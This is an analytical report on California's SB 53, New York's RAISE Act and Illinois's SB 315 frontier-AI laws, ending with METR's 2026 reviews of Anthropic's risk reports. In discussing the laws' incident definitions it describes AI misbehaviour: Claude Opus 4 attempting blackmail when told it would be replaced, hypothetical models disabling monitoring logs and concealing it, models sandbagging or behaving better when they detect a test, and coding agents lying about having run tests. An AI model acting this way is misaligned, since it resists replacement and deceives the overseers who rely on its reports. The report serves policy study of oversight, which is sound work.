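The July version would have required if-then commitments more explicitly. Committee staff had noticed that companies reported their results in terms of thresholds. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Staff argued that published thresholds would let outside experts test the same models and check the companies' claims. Wiener agreed to amendments that would have required developers to publish their thresholds, how they assessed them, and what they would do at each one. Developers would also have had to report the first time a model crossed a threshold as an incident.

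Neither requirement is in the final text. The September analysis lists these and other changes as responses to the bill's opponents.

| Subject | July text, with the committee's amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | State them, and the action the company will take at each | Describe how the company approaches thresholds and mitigations |
| "Dangerous capability" | A separate term for four abilities | No separate term; "catastrophic risk" lists three kinds of conduct |
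| Access to model weights | Report any unauthorised access | Report it only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Internal-use assessments | Publish them | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
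| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July text of the bill required companies to describe their practices "in specific detail". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce compared this to a bank publishing the positions of its security cameras. It also argued that a developer should be free to switch to a better safeguard without breaking its own protocol. The security concern was reasonable, although the July text already allowed redactions for security reasons. Legislators loosened the requirement, so that a company had to describe how it "approaches" each topic.

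The coalition also complained that "dangerous capability", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" overlapped, and that ordinary software can "assist in a cyberattack", one of the four dangerous capabilities. In the final text, a catastrophic risk must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a hacker uses a model to write malware and then directs an attack that kills 60 hospital patients, the hacker's involvement probably puts the attack outside this shorter definition. Google's early-warning level covered this kind of help to human attackers, so the law requires less on this point than some companies already did.

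In July, committee staff strongly supported audits, comparing developers without independent oversight to students who grade their own exams. They set the start date at 2030 so that a market for auditors could develop. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its protocol and listed any passages too unclear to check. By September, the audits had been dropped. Staff acknowledged that audits matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, but did not name the opponents who had asked for their removal. Illinois revived the idea in 2026.

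Legislators narrowed whistleblower protections more than the coalition of trade groups had asked. The coalition did not want the bill to classify contractors as employees, but suggested protecting both under a new term, "covered person". The final text leaves contractors out. Staff noted that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers unprotected, although companies hire red-teamers specifically to find dangerous behaviour. Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the Act, and large developers must give them an internal channel for reporting anonymously.

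SB 53 still covers companies' internal use of their models, but it does not make their assessments of the risks public. Staff had wanted companies to publish these assessments because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. Instead, companies send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The trade groups still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that hackers might steal them from the state. SB 1047 would have required companies to assess a new model before using it internally, whereas SB 53 requires them only to describe how they review decisions to use a model extensively, and it does not define "extensive" use.

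Some of the changes to penalties were worse for companies. The July text capped the fine for an unknowing and harmless violation at $10,000, and gave companies 30 days to correct a first one. The final text has neither protection. In theory, a late report could lead to a fine of up to $1 million, although the amount must depend on the severity of the violation. The trade groups complained in September and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, without success.

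### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The committee's September list of supporters includes the University of California, labour unions and research organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the list, and it was not among the registered supporters in July. In its letter, the company contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

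Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed in either group.

Chamber of Progress criticized SB 53 for a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition made a better case against the revenue threshold, quoting the working group and arguing that a small company's model could be just as dangerous. Lawmakers conceded in the Act's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that this might require another law.

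### Marginal risk and publicly accessible information

The working group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. The trade groups wanted the bill to adopt this standard. The final text never uses the term, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already find that information "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than in a foundation model, the Act's term for a general-purpose AI model.

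This wording prevents developers from using each other's releases as an excuse. SB 53 excludes every foundation model as a source, whatever its size, while SB 1047 excluded only the largest models and their derivatives. The wording is less clear about a chatbot's answer posted on a public website, because the website is not a foundation model but the information came from one.

A classroom exercise at MIT, which committee staff cite as evidence of biological risk, shows why the word "form" matters. Within an hour, students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The chatbots also explained how someone might make them and which DNA suppliers might not screen orders. The exclusion covers the pathogens' names, which are in textbooks. The rest may also be public, but spread over many papers and websites. Staff think this kind of synthesis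 separates a frontier model from a search engine, which suggests that a complete plan would not be in "substantially similar form". A company's lawyers could argue that it would be, since every fact in the plan was public.

The exercise had no comparison group that used only search engines, so it doesn't measure how much the chatbots added. The Act doesn't require such a measurement either. Its exclusion depends on whether information is publicly available, whereas OpenAI's 2023 grades compared a model's usefulness with a textbook's. Public information can still take an untrained person months to find and understand.

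The exclusion also covers only information, so the Act hardly accounts for marginal risk in a model's actions. When a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, the Act does not require comparing it with attacks that people could already launch using ordinary software. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but this requirement concerns its part in one event, not whether it increased the danger overall.

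### Critical safety incidents and the exception for tests

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

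Under the July text, a company that discovered intruders had copied its model's weights would have had 15 days to report the theft. Under the final text, it need not report the theft until someone is hurt and the company connects the injury to the stolen copy. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

Both versions have some support in the working group's report. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a broad definition could bury important reports among trivial ones, but they also noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses. They suggested letting agencies widen the criteria over time. SB 53 gives no agency that power. The Department of Technology reviews which models and companies the Act covers, but not the definition of an incident, and it can only make recommendations to the legislature.

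The Act's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" slightly differently, so that unauthorised access to weights also counts if it causes property damage. Because this definition helps determine which employees are protected, an employee who works on preventing access that would damage only property may be protected even though the company would not have to report such an incident. The difference may be a drafting slip.

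The fourth kind of incident does not require an injury. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations protects companies that test rigorously. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer. The exception probably applies here because the researchers set up the situation to see whether the model would misbehave.

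The exception does not cover every test. If a model disables a monitoring log during a test of its programming skills and conceals this, the exception does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. The same reasoning applies to a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly, provided that such a test counts as "monitoring". Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often tell when someone is testing them, so it matters that the drafters avoided treating everything that happens in a test as harmless.

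Legislators added the condition about catastrophic risk after July, and it may exclude many of these cases. Without it, companies might have had to report every coding agent that lied about having run its tests. The condition requires a company that catches a model tampering with a log to decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that. If the company decides that it does not, the state may never learn of the episode.

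### The eight distinctions in the final text

| Distinction | Treatment in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Capability or compute | Compute and revenue determine which companies must comply; each company sets its own capability thresholds |
| Promising to act or describing an approach | The company has to describe its approach, and must then comply with what it wrote |
| Added or existing risk | The law excludes public information but has no baseline for a model's own actions |
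| Release or internal use | Release requires a public report; internal use requires confidential summaries |
| Behaviour inside or outside a test | The law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it |
| Near miss or harm | Companies report harm; deception is the only kind of near miss they must report |
| Evaluation or audit | Companies describe their own evaluations and any outside ones; nobody has to audit them |
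| Original or derived model | The law has no term for derived models |

SB 53 made derived models less contentious by dropping the duty of care that SB 1047 would have imposed. A small firm that fine-tunes a large model does not become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the firm itself uses. The original developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but the Act does not specify whether these include versions that others have modified. The trade groups asked legislators to exclude such versions explicitly, but the legislators did not.

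### Flexible rules or a duty that companies write themselves

Supporters can defend the lack of fixed standards on scientific grounds. The working group found that methods for evaluating AI models lack the rigour of testing in more established fields, and company thresholds were still changing. Anthropic's early 2025 definition of ASL-3 differed noticeably from the one it published in 2023. A statute that fixed the 2023 wording would have needed amending within two years, and companies might have kept running outdated tests in the meantime. Under SB 53, companies can adopt better tests as soon as these become available.

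The law also prevents companies from quietly abandoning their promises. Companies that missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework faced no penalty, but a large frontier developer that fails to publish one now violates California law. A developer that weakens a published promise must also publish its reasons, which journalists, researchers and its own employees can then challenge.

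Critics can reply that a company risks a fine if it commits to a specific safeguard by a specific date and is late, while a competitor that promises "appropriate" measures risks very little. This gives company lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments, and most policies already had few.

The critics' case is stronger against the final text than against the July version. The July version would have required an auditor to identify, every year, the promises that were too vague to check, and to send the attorney general a summary of the findings. Companies would still have been free to choose their own thresholds and safeguards, the flexibility supporters value. Under the final text, the attorney general has to rely on what companies publish and report, and on what their employees are willing to disclose.

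## The RAISE Act in New York, rewritten after it passed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stricter than SB 53 when it passed and is now nearly a copy of it. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and both houses passed it on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to replace most of it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

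New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed, through what is called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor agrees on changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders and signs the original bill, and legislators then introduce a second bill to make the changes. Some chapter amendments are technical corrections, but the RAISE Act amendment repealed and replaced the whole June text, and the Senate passed it 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it was apparently in force for about a week in March before the second bill postponed and replaced it.

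Bores originally wanted companies to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who point out risks, and disclose major incidents. Legislators removed the outside review and the employee protections before the June vote. Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the employee section. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), attributes both removals to the later amendment, but the June text contains neither provision.

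### The June text and the final text

The table compares the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | June 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Required document | A "safety and security protocol" with reasonable protections against critical harm | A frontier AI framework that describes in detail how the company handles SB 53's ten topics |
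| Dangerous models | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such rule |
| "Deploy" | Use a model, or make it available to others | Make a model available to others |
| Large developer | Has spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Has over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Distilled model | Covered if training it took over $5 million in computing power | No separate rule |
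| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and events such as stolen weights that show an increased risk of it | The same four kinds as in SB 53 |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
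| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

Companies write both the protocol and the framework themselves, but the June text set a standard for what a protocol had to contain. It had to describe protections that, if they worked, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm." The attorney general could therefore have argued that a document describing weak protections did not count as a protocol. With a framework, as in California, the company decides how much protection to promise.

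The bar on dangerous models was the strongest part of the June text. It covered internal use, because "deploy" included using a model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that found an unreasonable risk could not have let its own engineers write ordinary software with the model. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation under the June text, whereas the final text mentions only fines. Under the final text, as under SB 53, a large developer that finds a serious risk may release the model if it publishes a summary of the finding and its own framework doesn't forbid the release.

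Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This criticism is fair for the ban on dangerous models, since the June text never defined "unreasonable risk", but weaker for the rules on company size and distillation, which specified dollar amounts.

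The change from spending to revenue matters most for companies that spend heavily on training but earn little. A startup that has spent $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year was a large developer under the June text. Under the final text, it has only the lighter duties that SB 53 gives smaller developers, and again there is no fine for ignoring them. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) notes that the revenue test would also leave out Chinese companies that earn less but build powerful models.

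A revenue test avoids the flaw in SB 1047's cost threshold, which would have exempted larger models as computing got cheaper. The final text also removes the $100 million cost condition from the definition of a frontier model.

Some of the wording borrowed from California improved the bill. The June text treated a model's unrequested behaviour as a reportable incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, with no exception for tests. A blackmail attempt that researchers had deliberately provoked might have qualified, so the companies that tested most rigorously would have had the most to report. The final text includes California's exception for tests designed to elicit deception. It also requires companies to follow their own frameworks and to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

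### Distillation and the $5 million line

Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. The smaller model can gain much of the stronger one's ability with far less computation, so a law that classifies models only by the number of operations used in training may not cover it.

The June text defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from one of these, if the computing power used to train the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* that the second definition was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models by distillation.

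The clause was too weak for this purpose. Nearly every duty in the June text applied only to large developers, meaning companies that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. A startup that distilled a rival's model for $6 million and had trained nothing else would have a frontier model, but it would not be a large developer and would have no duties. It would need to distil 17 such models to pass $100 million.

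The definition had other gaps. It covered only "supervised" techniques, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, so it might not have covered a student trained by having the teacher score its attempts. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the definition did not specify which tests would determine this. And because the teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, a model distilled from a student was not covered.

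The clause would have made a clear difference at companies that were already large developers. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a frontier model and then distils it into a cheaper version for $20 million. Under the June text, the company would have had to write a protocol for the cheaper version, keep records of its tests, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable.

The final text has no distillation clause, so it treats a distilled model like any other general-purpose model and covers it if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's conclusion that the law does not cover distilled models is nearly right. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which a model exactly met both June thresholds, $20 million buys 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold, and the startup's $6 million buys 6% of it.

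The natural reading of the final text excludes the teacher's computation from the student's total. A model's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or "other material modifications" to an existing model, but distillation trains a different model and leaves the teacher unchanged. If the developer starts from an existing model and fine-tunes it on the teacher's answers, the earlier training of that model does count. Even so, a company becomes a frontier developer only through computing power that it uses itself.

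Under the final text, a company that distils a frontier model cheaply therefore has no duties for the distilled model, whether the company is a startup or has billions in revenue. The large company must still publish a framework for its frontier models, but it need not include the distilled model, issue a transparency report for it or report incidents involving it. If it chose to include its distilled models in the framework, it would probably have to keep that promise.

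The amendment also removed the June text's requirement that large developers describe how they tested whether someone could use a model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Since some distilled models counted as frontier models, this included testing what others could learn from a teacher model's answers. SB 53's wording on protecting unreleased weights does not replace this requirement, because a distiller needs only the answers.

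### The negotiation in December 2025

Hochul began the final negotiation on 9 December by replacing the entire bill with SB 53, almost word for word. This removed the distillation clause, and Lapowsky reports no objection to that clause in particular. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said. Another complained that SB 53, which "was always meant to be a floor", would become the ceiling.

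The governor, Bores and Gounardes reached a deal within ten days. The sponsors had received her draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and City & State reported that legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a stronger description of the framework, and an office to oversee AI. They did not recover the spending threshold or the bar on unsafe models.

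Technology companies had lobbied for most of what the final text contains, though they did not write it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent over $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. A political committee funded by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress.

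Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Dayen, of The American Prospect, reports that the investor Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her, as did supporters of the bill. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations don't affect government decisions. The timing is suspicious but doesn't show why she chose California's text. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, so copying the whole law went further than the local industry had asked.

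After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the law's alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that Hochul called the law a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. Bores told Route Fifty that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes called the RAISE Act the strongest AI safety law in the country.

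OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that they supported the law and liked having similar legislation in two large states, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The article also reports that both companies, along with Google and Meta, lobbied against the bill for a year, but gives little evidence for this. At a city council hearing in October 2026, it reports, representatives of all four could not promise to withhold a model that had not passed independent safety tests. The June text's ban on unreasonable risk would have limited their freedom to release such a model, though it did not require independent tests.

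### What New York has that California lacks

Two small changes to the framework duty may matter. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that writes only that it "may consider" further safeguards would find that harder to defend in New York, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two framework duties identical. New York's attorney general can seek a fine if a required document is not "compliant", and could argue that one vague sentence is not a detailed description. California's legislators had dropped wording similar to New York's after trade groups warned about security. New York addresses that concern by allowing redactions.

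The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline, but it no longer covers the near misses it was meant for. In New York, a company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. But New York adopted California's definition of an incident, so neither state requires a company to report a theft of model weights before someone is hurt. The June text would have required a company to report the theft itself if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

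New York also lacks something that California has. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

The biggest addition is the oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Large frontier developers must register with it, disclose their major owners and pay a share of its costs. Those that fail to register face a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Developers also need DIGIT's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than every three months. From 2028, DIGIT will report each year on incidents and recommend changes to the law.

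DIGIT can make rules to implement the Act, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. The Act allows DIGIT to consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as having companies send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. DIGIT could probably explain by rule how much detail a framework needs, but it probably couldn't restore the distillation clause, because the Act itself defines "frontier model". It might still ask large developers to publish information about models they have distilled.

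Hochul said in September that the state could look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Requiring one would go well beyond reporting, and the act's final text does not clearly authorize it. The oversight office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

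A new state centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced models independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks and reports. The state hopes to involve more than 80 researchers. Shanklin (2026), in *New York will independently test AI models*, describes the centre as checking companies' work instead of taking their word for it. But the Act gives the state no right to test a model before release. It also drops a provision of the June text that let the attorney general read a company's safety protocol with almost no redactions. The centre may therefore depend on companies' cooperation, unless DIGIT can require more by rule.

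### Uniform rules and lost wording

The case for uniform rules is strongest where two states would otherwise ask for the same information in different forms. With one definition of catastrophic risk and one list of topics, a company can write a single framework for both states, and its engineers can spend their time testing instead of reconciling documents. Separate definitions of an incident would also have forced staff to apply two legal tests in the first hours of an emergency.

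This argument doesn't explain the loss of the distillation clause. New York could have used California's framework, reports and definition of catastrophic risk, and also applied them to distilled models. Companies would have had more models to cover, but no conflicting rules to follow. The same is true of reporting stolen weights, since a company that reports a theft to New York breaks no rule in California.

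The clause as written was open to reasonable objections. Deciding whether a student model has "similar or equivalent capabilities" would have been difficult, and California's legislators had removed a comparable test from SB 1047. New York's legislators could have named the relevant tests or applied the rule only to companies that were already large developers. Instead, the clause was dropped when New York copied SB 53. California had written that bill to make the largest companies disclose their practices, and had no reason to include a rule aimed at cheap copies of their models.

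New York rewrote the act but did not gain full uniformity with California. The law firm Wiley calls the result "another unique state standard" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), mainly because the deadline differs. In September 2026, six months after New York adopted most of California's law, a White House official complained to Spangler of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

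## SB 315 in Illinois, which requires a yearly audit

Illinois took most of its AI safety law from California and New York but added a yearly audit by an outside organisation, which neither state requires. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move beyond relying on what companies report about themselves.

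The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles the California and New York laws. It defines large frontier developers, catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents almost exactly as California does, and it also requires companies to describe only how they "approach" the same ten topics in a frontier AI framework. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the registration of large developers and the $3 million maximum fine for repeat violations match New York's.

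Under SB 315, a company may release a model without an auditor's approval, and the yearly audit is not tied to any release. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) incorrectly reports that the law requires the largest companies to prove their systems are safe before the public can use them.

### From hiring the auditor to publishing the report

The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers and begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Most of the Act takes effect in 2027, but the duty to have a framework also begins in 2028. A company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

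The company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has worked with a few AI researchers could therefore qualify. No state body licenses auditors or approves the company's choice.

Under the Act, an auditor is independent if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other and its fee does not depend on the result. A consulting firm that earned $500,000 from a developer for the audit and $20 million for unrelated advice would have a strong reason to keep its client happy. But it is unclear whether a large contract counts as a "financial interest", which more naturally means owning shares or lending money. US law bars accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit,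 but SB 315 has no equivalent rule. It also has no rule about friendships, past employment or how many years in a row the same auditor may serve. It does require the auditor to list its staff on the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but "materials" most naturally means documents and data.

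In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, and explain any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power to do their jobs. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

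Even the attorney general has no clear right to the full report. Under the Act, officials can get the report on request, but only "with redactions". The Act's public-records rules do cover the case where officials hold an unredacted copy, which they could perhaps obtain through a lawsuit or with the company's consent.

A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has an earlier violation. A critical audit report does not itself lead to a fine, but failing to follow a published framework is a separate violation, and the attorney general may be able to prove it with evidence from the report. California's attorney general has no comparable source of information under SB 53.

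### Capabilities, safeguards and compliance

"Outside review" can mean at least three kinds of work, which require different skills and evidence.

| Question | How a reviewer would answer it | What an Illinois auditor must establish |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Test the model, or examine the company's tests closely | Whether the company ran the tests it promised |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Attack the safeguards and judge the remaining risk | Whether the promised safeguards were in place |
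| Did the company follow its own policy? | Compare the company's records with its policy | Whether it "substantially complied" |

A company's framework might promise to test whether each model can help with biological weapons. It might also promise to withhold any model that gives substantial help to people with an undergraduate science degree until safeguards are ready. An auditor would look for the test's results and date, the record of the release decision, and evidence that the safeguards were working by the release date. If the company released the model before testing it, the auditor should report a deviation.

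Suppose the company tested on time but badly, giving two biologists one afternoon with the model. The company has kept its promise unless the framework specified how thorough the test must be. An auditor could criticise the test when assessing internal controls, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat it or decide whether the model is dangerous. A company can also set the threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, and pass every audit until then.

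Vague promises such as "may consider" leave an auditor with almost nothing to check. The audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53 would have made auditors list such passages. Illinois auditors may recommend improvements, but they don't have to point out vague wording.

The auditor still has to check more than the framework, because the audited section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to compare a company's public claims with its internal evidence. If a company announced that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests when its own tests showed that they block only 60%, an auditor should notice. But the Act exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely believed a flawed test result is exempt only if its statement was also reasonable.

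The audit doesn't directly cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the Act. An auditor can check whether a company followed the incident procedures in its framework, but the Act doesn't explicitly ask the auditor to check whether the company reported every incident to the state on time. This may be an oversight. Illinois will let companies comply with equivalent federal rules instead of parts of its own law, but only if those rules require outside audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. The condition for replacing the Illinois audit seems stricter on incident reporting than the audit itself.

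### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

Voluntary reviewers have already tried to answer the harder questions about capabilities and safeguards. METR, the nonprofit that advised Anthropic on its first safety policy, reviewed several of the company's risk reports in 2026. In these reports, Anthropic gives its own arguments about how dangerous its models are.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work or otherwise act against their wishes. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version, shared a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was mainly concerned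 that the model might recognise an alignment test and behave better during it. METR based some of its confidence on evidence from outside the report, namely that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

In its May review, METR (2026) assessed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had supported this partly with a survey of people using the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An Illinois auditor could have passed the same report without comment, unless Anthropic had promised better evidence in its framework.

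The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

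By then, METR had begun a much deeper investigation into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

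METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers can check little of it themselves because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

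In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An Illinois auditor would check whether Anthropic had assessed the threshold as its framework described, not what the models could do. If it had, and the framework left the final judgment to the company, Anthropic would probably pass the audit even if METR was right.

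The private version of Anthropic's report also differed in tone from the public one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An Illinois auditor would be entitled to see both versions and would have to consider whether the public one was misleading. Anthropic could reply that its wording matched its central estimate, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low.

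### Whether METR is independent enough

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR understaffed and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

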